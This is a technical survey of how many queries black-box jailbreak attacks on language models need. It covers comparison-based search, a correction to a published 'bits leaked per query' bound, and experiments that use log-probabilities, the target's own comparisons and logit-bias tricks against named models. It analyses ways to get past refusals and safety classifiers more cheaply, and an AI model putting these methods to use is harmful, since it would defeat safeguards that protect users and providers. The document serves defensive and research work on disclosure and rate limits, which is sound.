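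For smooth functions that aren't convex, the theorems usually guarantee only that the search finds a point where the score is nearly flat, and the target might still refuse that prompt. The first two predictions hold in this weaker sense. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues point out that exact rankings take the same order of queries as exact scores. Their method uses noisy comparisons on a function that varies in only $k$ directions. To find a point with gradient length $\varepsilon$, it needs order $k/(\delta_0^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons if they are equally reliable for every pair, and order $k^2/\varepsilon^4$ if they become less reliable near ties. For $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second bound is 1,000 times the first, ignoring constant factors, including $\delta_0$.

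The $k^2/\varepsilon^4$ result also assumes that each answer comes with a confidence level, which is usually low for near-ties. Uncertain answers then add little noise to a vote, and the number of repeats grows with the inverse of the oracle's advantage instead of its inverse square. Chen and colleagues' method for plain one-bit answers has a higher bound, of order $d^2/\varepsilon^6$. An attacker could therefore need many fewer queries if the target stated its confidence accurately, but Zhang and colleagues observed only a few distinct values of stated confidence.

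### A likely opening is not a harmful answer

An attacker who reads log-probabilities usually tries to make an agreeable opening more likely, but wants a harmful answer. The chance of getting one by way of that opening is

$$P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{opening}).$$

The log-probabilities of the opening measure only the first factor. Once that factor is close to 1, raising it further can't help, however good the feedback is.

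Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this problem in *AdvPrefix*. They ran 800 attacks on four open models with GCG, a method that reads the target's internal gradients, and labelled every reply by hand. As the opening became more likely, the models refused outright less often but gave more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Forcing the model to begin with the opening eliminated direct refusals but did not raise the success rate much. GCG had more information about its score than any black-box attacker gets, so the problem lay in the score. Using openings chosen to suit each model raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%.

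This mismatch may explain a result that seems to contradict the first prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1 mini, a search using log-probabilities succeeded on 56% of requests, while one that asked the model to compare prompts succeeded on 98%, even though scores are at least as informative as comparisons of the same function. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for an agreeable opening triggered the model's defences. The two searches also followed different protocols, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

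The score can match the goal better when the obstacle is a separate safety classifier. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one automated search against Anthropic's deployed classifiers and obtained 135 reusable prompt additions. The additions that lowered the classifier's score further did not make the model's answers any worse. With these additions, Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 2% of its performance on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, which stood in for harmful requests. Under 28 other kinds of jailbreak, the average loss on the same questions was 7.7% for Opus 4.6 and 33.1% for the weaker Haiku 4.5.

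The success density $p$ also depends on what counts as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model responded to 50 unaltered forbidden requests 100 times each. A check for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, while two other judges found one for 80% and 50% of the requests. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. An attacker who lacks the requested knowledge may be unable to tell whether an answer meets this standard, and so may not know when to stop.

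### Good first guesses and early stopping

Attackers rarely start from a random string. The starting prompts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which came from earlier work, succeeded before any search on 54% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, 28% to GPT-4.1 mini and 8% to Llama-3.1-8B, but on none to three other models. For smooth convex functions, starting half as far from the minimum halves $\sqrt{A}$ and therefore the order of the number of queries. When the attacker sees only outcomes, a good starting prompt can help much more. If it raises $p$ from one in a million to one in a hundred, the average number of queries falls from a million to 100.

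Attackers can draw good guesses from suffixes that worked on earlier requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 suffixes, each optimized for a single request to a small open model, Gemma2-2B. When tested on 741 requests, most of the suffixes worked on at least 2% of them. If each suffix worked on a random 2% of requests, an attacker with a new request would expect to try about 50 suffixes before one succeeded.

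Attackers can also stop sooner than the searcher in the theorems, who has to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines jailbreaking as a feasibility problem, in which the attacker needs to find any prompt whose reply passes a yes-or-no check. Such a prompt may score far below the best. If closing 90% of the largest possible starting gap is enough, then $A = 20$, and Dorn and colleagues' main lower bound doesn't apply, because it holds only from $A = 32$ up. If the target samples its replies at random, the attacker could stop improving a prompt once it has a 10% chance of working and resend it about ten times.

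### Why the working dimension may be small

It is not obvious what $d$ should be for a prompt. The 20-token addition has a million possible token-and-position pairs. If the model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, the addition has 81,920 coordinates. But the score may depend on far fewer quantities, and researchers measure this in several ways:

- A gradient is sparse if only $s$ of its $d$ slopes are large enough to matter.
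- The intrinsic dimension is $k$ if the score depends on only $k$ combinations of the coordinates.
- The effective rank is the sum of the function's curvatures in all directions divided by the largest of them.

The quantities $s$ and $k$ can differ. If a score is the sum of 20 numbers, all 20 affect it equally, so $s = 20$, but the score depends only on one combination of them, their sum, so $k = 1$.

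Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, used sparsity to reduce the number of comparisons. Their method, SCOBO, repeats these steps:

1. Draw $m$ random directions $z_i$ and compare the current point with a nearby point in each. Record $y_i = 1$ if the oracle reports a rise and $-1$ if it reports a fall.
2. Among the candidate vectors $g$ of length at most 1 whose entries' absolute values add up to at most $\sqrt{s}$, find the one that maximizes $\sum_i y_i\, z_i^\top g$. The second limit favours vectors with few large entries.
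3. Take a step downhill, in the direction of $-g$.

To estimate the gradient's direction with an error of at most $\eta$, the method needs

$$m \ge \frac{C}{\eta^4\delta_0^2}\, s\log\frac{2d}{s}$$

comparisons, where $C$ is a constant. For $s = 10$, the term $s\log(2d/s)$ is 53 in 1,000 dimensions and only 122 in a million. The whole search takes order $s\,\varepsilon^{-3/2}\delta_0^{-2}$ comparisons, up to logarithms. However, $1/\eta^4$ is 10,000 for an error of 0.1, so in 1,000 dimensions bisection may well be cheaper when answers are exact. The proof also assumes convexity and comparisons that are equally reliable near ties.

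The method of El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues doesn't require knowing which combinations matter. It takes a random step and keeps it if the oracle ranks the new point as better. Any part of the step in an irrelevant direction leaves the score unchanged, so the number of comparisons depends on $k$, not $d$.

Searching in a few random directions at a time does not have the same effect if the function varies in all $d$ directions. In *A note on the complexity of random subspace model-based methods*, Cartis and Roberts (2026) showed that such a search still needs order $d/\varepsilon^2$ scores to find a nearly flat point, because a few random directions capture only a small part of the gradient. For the harder task of also ruling out downward curvature, random directions improved on the standard bound only when the effective rank was low.

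Effective rank can be small even if every direction matters a little. Suppose one of 1,000 directions has curvature 100 and each of the others has 0.1. The curvatures add up to about 200, twice the largest, so the effective rank is about 2. *Why Does Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization Work?* (2026) proves a bound that depends on this sum and the largest curvature, and only weakly on $d$. The method in *Parameter-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization with Ellipsoidal Sampling* (2026) needs a stricter condition. Its bound includes the square of the number of relevant directions, so in 1,000 dimensions that number must be well below 32 for the method to help.

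According to *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), the evidence that language models have low effective rank is indirect, and measuring the rank takes a lot of computation. That evidence also concerns changes to a model's weights, which a black-box attacker can't make. Studies of refusal are more relevant. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions in models' internal activity that control refusal and span up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found mostly distinct directions, some of them nearly perpendicular. Both five and 11 are far smaller than 81,920. But these researchers could change the internal activity directly, while an attacker can only change tokens, and nobody has shown that a few combinations of token choices control those directions.

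Most token positions appear to matter. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) removed the least important tokens from additions of 20 or 30 tokens and could drop only 1.5% to 7.5% on average, depending on the attack and the length. This is evidence against a small $s$ for positions but not against a small $k$, since the sum of 20 numbers depends on all 20 but is only one combination of them. An experiment could test $k$ by lengthening the addition from 20 tokens to 40. If the extra tokens only offer new ways to vary the same few combinations, the number of queries should barely change.

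## The "bits leaked per query" bound and its test on seven models

The predictions for prompts depend on the shape of the target's score, which nobody has measured. In October 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin proposed a rule that instead depends only on how much information each reply reveals. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, selected their paper as a Spotlight. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, recommended the rule to companies deciding what their services should reveal.

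The proof contains an error, and the rule is false for yes-or-no properties such as whether an attack succeeded. A similar rule holds for guessing hidden strings. In the experiments, attacks took fewer queries when models revealed more, but the results don't establish why.

### The claimed minimum

The signal $Z$ is everything the attacker sees after one query, which may include the text of the reply, logits and the model's visible reasoning. The target property $T$ is what the attacker wants to find out. It can be a yes-or-no fact or a whole hidden string, such as the instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

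$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries, where $I(Z;T)$ is the mutual information between the two, in bits per query. If each reply gives away 0.1 bits and the attacker accepts a 1% failure rate, the formula gives $6.64/0.1$, or 67 queries. Doubling the information halves the number. For adaptive attacks, $I$ is the most information that any single prompt can extract.

### Where the proof fails

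The check below is original and does not come from a published reply. The preprint and the conference version contain the same proof, which has three steps:

1. Fano's inequality relates errors to uncertainty. A yes-or-no property with equally likely answers starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the attacker can guess it with error rate $\varepsilon$, the uncertainty left after all the replies is at most the binary entropy, $h(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$.
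2. $N$ replies supply at most $N$ times as much information as the most informative single query, or $NI$ bits.
3. The uncertainty left is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, so $NI$ must be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

The third step doesn't follow. An upper limit on the uncertainty that remains is not a lower limit on the information that the replies supplied. The first two steps give only

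$$N \ge \frac{1 - h(\varepsilon)}{I},$$

and the numerator can never exceed 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

| Accepted error rate | Claimed minimum | Minimum from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.32/I$ | $0.53/I$ |
| 1% | $6.64/I$ | $0.92/I$ |
| 0.1% | $9.97/I$ | $0.99/I$ |

No proof could establish the claim, because it fails in a simple case. If $Z$ reveals $T$ outright, then $I$ is 1 bit and one query is enough for an error rate of zero. But the formula requires at least seven queries for a 1% error rate, and the number grows without limit as the accepted error rate approaches zero.

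The rule also fails when signals are noisy. Suppose each reply gives the right answer about $T$ with probability 90%, independently of the others. Each reply then carries 0.53 bits, so the formula gives a minimum of 13 queries for a 1% error rate. But an attacker who asks five times and takes the majority answer is wrong only 0.86% of the time.

The second step has a separate problem when attacks are adaptive, because an early answer can make a later question much more informative. Suppose $T$ is an eight-bit code together with the number of the box that contains it, one of four, for a total of ten bits. One kind of query reveals the box number, which is two bits. Another opens a box of the attacker's choice, and at the start this reveals only about 2.8 bits on average, because the box is probably empty. By this step, two queries should reveal at most 5.6 bits, but an attacker who first asks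 for the number and then opens that box learns all ten. To repair the step, $I$ has to be the most that any query could reveal given anything the attacker might already have learned.

### The version for hidden strings

The rule works better when $T$ is one of $K$ equally likely strings. Fano's inequality then gives

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

Kaneko and Baldwin correctly derive this bound for repeated queries of the same kind, and it also covers adaptive attacks if $I$ has the broader meaning just described. For a random six-digit code and a 1% error rate, the numerator is 18.7 bits, so an attacker who learns half a bit per query needs at least 38 queries. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% raises the numerator only to 18.9 bits, because it depends mostly on the length of the code.

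They then replace the numerator with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which is smaller as long as $K$ is more than about $2/\varepsilon$. For any fixed $K$, that condition fails once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so the general law in their summary, which uses $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for every kind of target, doesn't follow. Their argument for continuous targets has a similar gap.

Other researchers use Fano's inequality in its valid form. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses it to derive a limit that holds for any attempt to reconstruct a user's prompt from a model's internal activity.

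The inequality also gives a lower bound on how much has leaked. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random four-digit number to keep secret and asked them to do harmless, unrelated tasks. The models refused every direct request for the number. But a decoder, a small model trained to spot its statistical traces in the text, recovered all four digits from Claude Opus 4.6's replies 82% of the time. With $K = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.18$, the inequality implies that the replies leaked at least 9.9 of the number's 13.3 bits.

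A single reply can carry far more than that. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extracted private data from the memory of AI assistants. It cites Kaneko and Baldwin and also analyses its attack in terms of information per query. One reply usually narrowed an item down to a short list, and the attacker could try up to 20 candidates. Narrowing a random nine-digit number to 20 candidates takes more than 25 bits, all supplied by that one reply. The valid bound then permits an attack in one or two queries, so it protects a secret only if the provider can keep $I$ small for every prompt an attacker might send.

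### Wald's test and the right measure of information

The factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ does belong in the query count for yes-or-no properties, but with a different measure of information. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, is a way to decide between two hypotheses with only as many observations as necessary. To use it, the attacker divides the probability of each reply if $T$ is true by its probability if $T$ is false, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The attacker stops when the total is far enough above or below zero.

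The average size of each addition, when $T$ is true, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_z P_1(z)\log_2\frac{P_1(z)}{P_0(z)},$$

where $P_1(z)$ and $P_0(z)$ are the probabilities of seeing signal $z$ when $T$ is true and when it is false. To keep both kinds of error at or below $\varepsilon$, an attacker needs on average at least

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{D}$$

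queries when $T$ is true, and swapping $P_1$ and $P_0$ gives the figure for when it is false. Taking the largest $D$ over all prompts extends the result to adaptive attacks.

The mutual information $I$ can't replace $D$ in this formula. For a yes-or-no property, $I$ is at most 1 bit, while $D$ has no upper limit and is infinite when some possible signal rules out the wrong answer. In the example with 90% reliable replies, $I$ is 0.53 bits and $D$ is 2.54 bits. If the attacker stops as soon as one answer leads the other by three replies, the error rate is 0.14% and the search takes 3.7 queries on average, the minimum for that error rate. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives 17.9 queries for the same error rate.

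"Bits Leaked per Query" presents Wald's test as proof that its lower bound is achievable. The main text treats $I$ as the average of the two divergences, one in each direction, and the appendix defines mutual information with a formula that is actually the divergence. The conclusion about the test is still true, because when both answers are equally likely beforehand, $D$ is always at least twice $I$, so about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries are enough on average, apart from a constant. For this task, the paper's formula is therefore an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, but a provider setting a rate limit needs a lower bound.

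### Guessing a property is not finding a prompt

Even a correct bound on guessing $T$ might not apply to jailbreaks. The theorem assumes $T$ stays fixed while the attacker asks about it, but in a jailbreak $T$ is a flag for success or refusal that can change with every prompt. The attacker can usually work out the flag from one reply, so the hard part is finding a prompt that changes it.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes attackers who infer information from those who force a model to produce a specific output. Holtzman and West's experiment in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) is a pure case of the first kind. They gave models a secret word and asked for a story that didn't reveal it, and a second model then tried to tell which of two stories went with the word. The stories leaked information about the word, but short jokes did not. Nobody had to get past a refusal, and the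 secret stayed the same throughout, as the theorem requires.

Even when a refusal fully reveals whether a prompt worked, it may give no clue about which prompt to try next, as in the Needle problem.

Fano's argument can be adapted to the search itself. Let $W$ be the full list of which prompts the target would answer. A prompt that the attacker picks without any feedback succeeds with probability at most $p$, the success density, if no candidate looks more promising than another. Raising that to $1-\varepsilon$ requires at least

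$$(1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1}{p} - h(\varepsilon)$$

bits of information about $W$. When one prompt in a million works and the attacker accepts a 1% failure rate, this is 19.7 bits, close to the 20 queries that the counting argument gave for one-bit answers. Dividing it by the most information about $W$ that any query can supply gives a valid minimum for jailbreaks. However, Kaneko and Baldwin measured information about the success flag, not about $W$.

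### Seven models, four levels of disclosure

The experiments covered seven models: three sizes of OLMo 2, two versions of Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini, which the paper labels "GPT-4". Kaneko and Baldwin ran three types of attack:

- **Jailbreaks** used forbidden requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. An attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful in any category.
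- **System-prompt leakage** aimed to recover a developer's hidden instructions. An attack succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 for similarity to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Relearning** aimed to recover textbook pages that the researchers had made the model forget, with the same similarity threshold.

The paper describes DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini as closed models and uses them only in the jailbreak experiments. Each attacker saw the model's text alone, with logits, with visible reasoning, or with both, and could send at most 2,000 queries.

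The two adaptive attacks were PAIR, in which a second language model reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt, and a modified version of GCG. The non-adaptive attack had the target model paraphrase the request until a version worked or the queries ran out.

According to the abstract, attackers needed about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. The results section reports a smaller reduction, "by roughly one order of magnitude", from revealing both logits and reasoning. The conclusion reports a larger one, from "thousands of queries to tens", although no attack could use more than 2,000 queries.

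The main test of the theory plotted the number of queries against the estimated mutual information, both on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the information, the points lie on a line with slope −1.

| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Smallest p-value for a difference from −1 | Slope, non-adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
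| OLMo 2, 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2, 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

The paper describes all seven adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1, with p-values above 0.05, but the p-value for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.039. This mistake matters little, because the set-up implies 17 combinations of model and attack type, and even if every true slope were −1, there would be about an even chance of at least one p-value that low. Unlike the non-adaptive slopes, the adaptive ones are close to −1.

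### What the slopes can show

A slope of −1 doesn't confirm the formula. The paper never gives $\varepsilon$ a numerical value, so the experiments can't test whether the number of queries grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Any rule that sets the number of queries to a constant divided by $I$ predicts the same slope, including the much weaker one from Fano's inequality. A lower bound also doesn't imply that real attacks stay at a fixed multiple of it, so the theorem doesn't explain the surprising result that GCG and PAIR both followed the line so closely.

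The information estimates for jailbreaks also have a problem. The moderation classifier decides success from the reply's text, so the text already contains all the information there is about the success flag, and adding logits or reasoning can't increase it. Kaneko and Baldwin nevertheless report that these extra signals added about 0.5 bits per query. Either their estimates missed information in the text, or the attacks produced a different mix of successes and refusals when they used the extra signals.

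The estimates came from RoBERTa, an older language model, with two new layers, trained to recognize which signals and success labels belong together. The MBZUAI researchers trained this network with three objectives, each of which gives a lower limit on the true information, and kept the highest result. They note that these figures are approximations. A learned estimate can miss some of the information. In Fairoze and colleagues' best two-digit results for Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder identified every number correctly, but its stated probabilities still implied 2.06 bits of uncertainty out of 6.64.

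If the mix of successes and refusals did change, blind guessing could produce a similar line. Suppose failures don't help the attacker choose the next query, and $p$ rises from 0.1% to 3%, perhaps because the attacker starts with better prompts. The average number of queries falls from 1,000 to 33, while the information in one outcome rises from 0.011 to 0.194 bits. The slope between those two points is −1.2, which is steeper than the measured slopes, so blind guessing doesn't fully explain them. But the example shows that the number of queries can fall as $I$ rises even when the attacker doesn't use the information.

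The researchers could have used the two tasks with hidden strings to test the version of the theorem that still holds. But on these tasks too, they estimated information about the success flag rather than about the string.

### How the attacks used the extra signals

GCG needs gradients, which closed models don't provide. The modified version described in the appendix didn't use them. It went through the added text one position at a time, tested "every candidate token" there, and kept the one that most favoured agreement over refusal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, testing all of them at one position would take 50 times the 2,000-query limit. The attack must have used a much shorter list of candidates or left many calls out of the count, but the paper doesn't specify which.

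The attack read the probabilities directly when logits were available and otherwise estimated them by sampling replies. If each estimate took ten samples and every sample counted as a query, sampling alone would make the attack need ten times as many queries with text as with logits, which is about the difference reported in the abstract. Hiding logits would then hinder this attack, but an attacker who uses text differently could avoid the extra queries.

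Attacks that use text alone don't always need a thousand queries. PAIR normally works this way, and it has needed far fewer in other experiments. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 35.3 calls per successful jailbreak for PAIR, including calls to the attacker's own model. However, the targets and the definition of success differed, and the average leaves out failed searches.

Logits don't always help either. Cui and colleagues tested a version of their extraction attack that also used the ten most likely tokens at each position. This raised the first-attempt success rate from 69.5% to 73.4% on GPT-5.4 but lowered it from 60.5% to 44.8% on GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison slightly favours the text-only version, which could try up to 20 candidates, while the version with token probabilities had to give one answer.

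The success criterion may also have affected the counts. A moderation classifier detects harmful content but doesn't check whether the reply does what the attacker asked. It might therefore count a vague but violent reply as a success and miss accurate instructions written in neutral language. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) instead uses two judges, one of which scores how far the reply fulfils the harmful request.

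### The cost of showing a model's reasoning

Kaneko told MBZUAI that the project began when DeepSeek started showing users its models' reasoning, which raised the question of whether this made attacks easier. It plausibly could, because the reasoning may show why the model is about to refuse, or that it came close to answering, and the attacker can use this to write the next prompt. An otherwise uninformative refusal would then give the attacker something like the written feedback that can replace many one-bit answers.

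The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the researchers may have changed how the models worked as well as what the attacker saw. They obtained reasoning from GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models by asking them to think step by step, but they don't say whether the models also reasoned when the attacker saw only the final text. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that models are easier to jailbreak when they reason before answering, so some of the drop to a few dozen queries could come from the reasoning itself. Hiding the reasoning would not remove that part of the risk. To separate the two effects, an experiment could have the model reason in both conditions and show the reasoning to only one group of attackers.

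### Less random replies

Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. A model divides its logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a lower temperature makes it choose the most likely tokens more often. They lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3. In separate runs, they lowered the nucleus sampling threshold from 0.95 to 0.5, which excludes more of the least likely tokens. Both changes made attacks take more queries, and the slope stayed near −1 at every setting.

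They conclude that less random replies leak less information, but their description of the plot suggests that lower leakage doesn't fully explain the extra queries. They report that the points shifted "upward in parallel", which means that attacks took more queries even at the same estimated leakage. If only leakage had changed, the points would have moved up and to the left along the same line. One possible reason for the shift is that a model with a low temperature rarely gives an unlikely reply. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working at a temperature of 1.0, an attacker who resends it has a fair chance of success within 100 tries, but at 0.3 the model may refuse almost every time. A lower temperature would help the attacker, however, once a prompt was more likely to work than not.

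## Experiments with log-probabilities and with the model's own judgement

An attacker who can read log-probabilities can jailbreak many models with a very simple search. If a service returns only text, the attacker can instead ask the target model which of two prompts is closer to working, and in jailbreak experiments this has succeeded about as often. But most of those searches were too short to show much about how many more queries an attacker needs without log-probabilities. In a harder test with pictures, replacing log-probabilities with comparisons sharply reduced the success rate on five of six models.

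### Random search with log-probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) showed in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, first released in 2024, that an attacker with log-probabilities needs little else. They combined a handwritten template with a short suffix, changed the suffix at random, and kept each change that made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only those it gave the top score counted as successes.

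Results on 50 forbidden requests depended heavily on the starting point. With Llama-2-7B, the template alone never succeeded. The search raised the success rate to 50%, or to 100% when it started from suffixes that had worked on easier requests. With R2D2, a model trained to resist such suffixes, the search raised the success rate only from 8% to 12%, while a different template succeeded on 90% of requests before any search.

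Each search could run for up to 10,000 iterations, but few needed that many. On Llama-3-8B, most requests took fewer than 200 when the search started from an earlier success, and fewer than 10% took 4,000.

The researchers also varied the suffix length. If the working dimension were small, longer suffixes should have taken about as many queries as shorter ones. But on Gemma-7B, suffixes of 25 tokens did better after 1,000 iterations than those of 40 or 60. This suggests that the working dimension grows with length, although the rule for how many tokens to change at once may have suited 25-token suffixes best.

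OpenAI's log-probabilities were also noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with settings that should have made the replies identical. The log-probability of the fourth-likeliest first token still ranged from about −3.7 to −3.1, nearly a factor of two in probability. A searcher can't distinguish an improvement smaller than this range from noise without repeating queries, so the theorems for noisy scores fit this service better than the theorems for exact scores. The search still reached 96% success.

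### When a service hides some of its scores

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a GPT-3.5 model through a service that returned only the top five log-probabilities. The goal was to make the model output exact harmful strings, which is harder than getting a harmful answer in any wording. A small open model screened the candidate prompts, so only 32 of every 8,192 went to the target. With at most 10 cents spent on queries per string, the attack succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings, including 28% that needed no search.

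The attack relied on logit bias, a setting that lets users add a fixed amount to a token's logit. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped this setting from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. Hayase and colleagues noted that attackers could still recover the missing values by bisection, but that this would take many more queries.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a binary search for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token, in which each query halves the remaining range. If the answer lies between 0 and 20, eleven queries locate it to within 0.01, so the logarithmic factor from the theorems also appears in a real service. Comparisons reveal the size of a difference here because the attacker can add a known amount to one side, which the searchers in the theorems could not do.

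Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered logits using only the tokens the model chose. With standard 32-bit arithmetic and a known range of scores, they could determine a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries. Hiding log-probabilities therefore gives limited protection if users can still set token biases.

An attacker who sees only the top few log-probabilities loses more with some scores than with others. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a limit of 20 was not critical, because they needed the log-probability of only one word and could usually get that word into the top 20. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) studied a safety signal that combines the logits of many words associated with refusal or compliance. For prompts made with GCG, the correlation was only 0.042 even with the 200 most likely tokens visible.

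Longer lists can also reveal information that isn't in the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about pictures. The top two logits mostly reflected things that affected the answer, such as blur. Larger sets of logits also revealed an object's material and size when the question mentioned neither. None of these papers measured how many more queries a jailbreak takes with five visible tokens than with 20.

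### Asking the target to rate or compare

Zhang and colleagues studied attackers who see only text. They first tested the target's own judgement on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose logits they could read. They altered a picture to stop the model from recognizing what it showed, and at each step asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. The ratings were mostly 0, 5 or 95, so they could not show small improvements.

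Comparisons worked better. When asked which of two pictures was less likely to contain the object, the model gave answers that, on average, followed the difference in logits. It wrongly preferred the new picture only when the two were close. Its more common mistake was missing a real improvement.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, found a similar but smaller advantage on ordinary exam questions. In earlier tests, GPT-4 had stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions. The researchers instead asked five models which of two questions they were more confident about, and combined many of these comparisons into scores, as chess ratings do. These scores were on average 3.5% better than directly stated confidence at picking out the questions a model had answered correctly.

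In the noisy-comparison model, errors near ties correspond to an exponent $\kappa$ above 1, so small improvements take many queries to detect. But the model also assumes that each answer is more likely right than wrong, and a target that often misses improvements may violate this assumption. Suppose the target recognizes 30% of improvements and wrongly accepts 5% of changes for the worse. If half of all changes are improvements, then 86% of accepted changes are improvements, and the search progresses at about a third of its normal speed. Majority voting would slow it further, because the chance of recognizing an improvement would fall from 30% towards zero as the number of votes increased.

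If only one proposed change in ten is an improvement, 60% of the accepted changes make the attack worse. The search can still succeed if each of these makes it only slightly worse.

Zhang and colleagues checked the errors against logits only for pictures. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports a related experiment in which four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then answered the same requests in a new conversation.

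| Model | Correct predictions, all requests | Requests refused 20–40% of the time | Requests refused 60–80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The results in the last two columns look poor partly because the models behaved inconsistently. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could not have predicted every outcome. Each request came in three wordings, so a refusal rate between 20% and 40% usually means one refusal in three. Always predicting the more common outcome would then be right about 67% of the time. Near the boundary, the Claude models did somewhat better than that, GPT-5.2 did about as well, and Llama did no better, and in some cases worse.

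Gondil also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues' faster method for noisy comparisons needs this kind of information, with low confidence when the two options are nearly tied. Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it gave the highest rating and about 80% of the time otherwise. GPT-5.2 was right 89.8% and about 83% of the time, respectively, so an attacker would learn much less from its confidence.

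### The jailbreak results

Zhang and colleagues then used comparisons to jailbreak six models, with 50 forbidden requests and a limit of 200 queries.

| Target | Success before search | With log-probabilities | With comparisons | Mean queries with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
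| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

The average of 79.3 queries for Claude Sonnet 4 must leave out at least some of the queries in failed searches. If the 60% of searches that failed had each counted as 200 queries, they alone would have brought the average to 120. If 79.3 covers only the 20 successes and the 30 failures each used all 200 queries, the attack took about 380 queries per successful jailbreak.

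The table can't be used to test the prediction that comparisons need only logarithmically more queries than scores. It gives no query counts for the log-probability search, and both methods reached 100% on three of the four models where both were possible. On the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, the gap is too large to be due to chance, but the log-probability search may have been optimizing the wrong objective.

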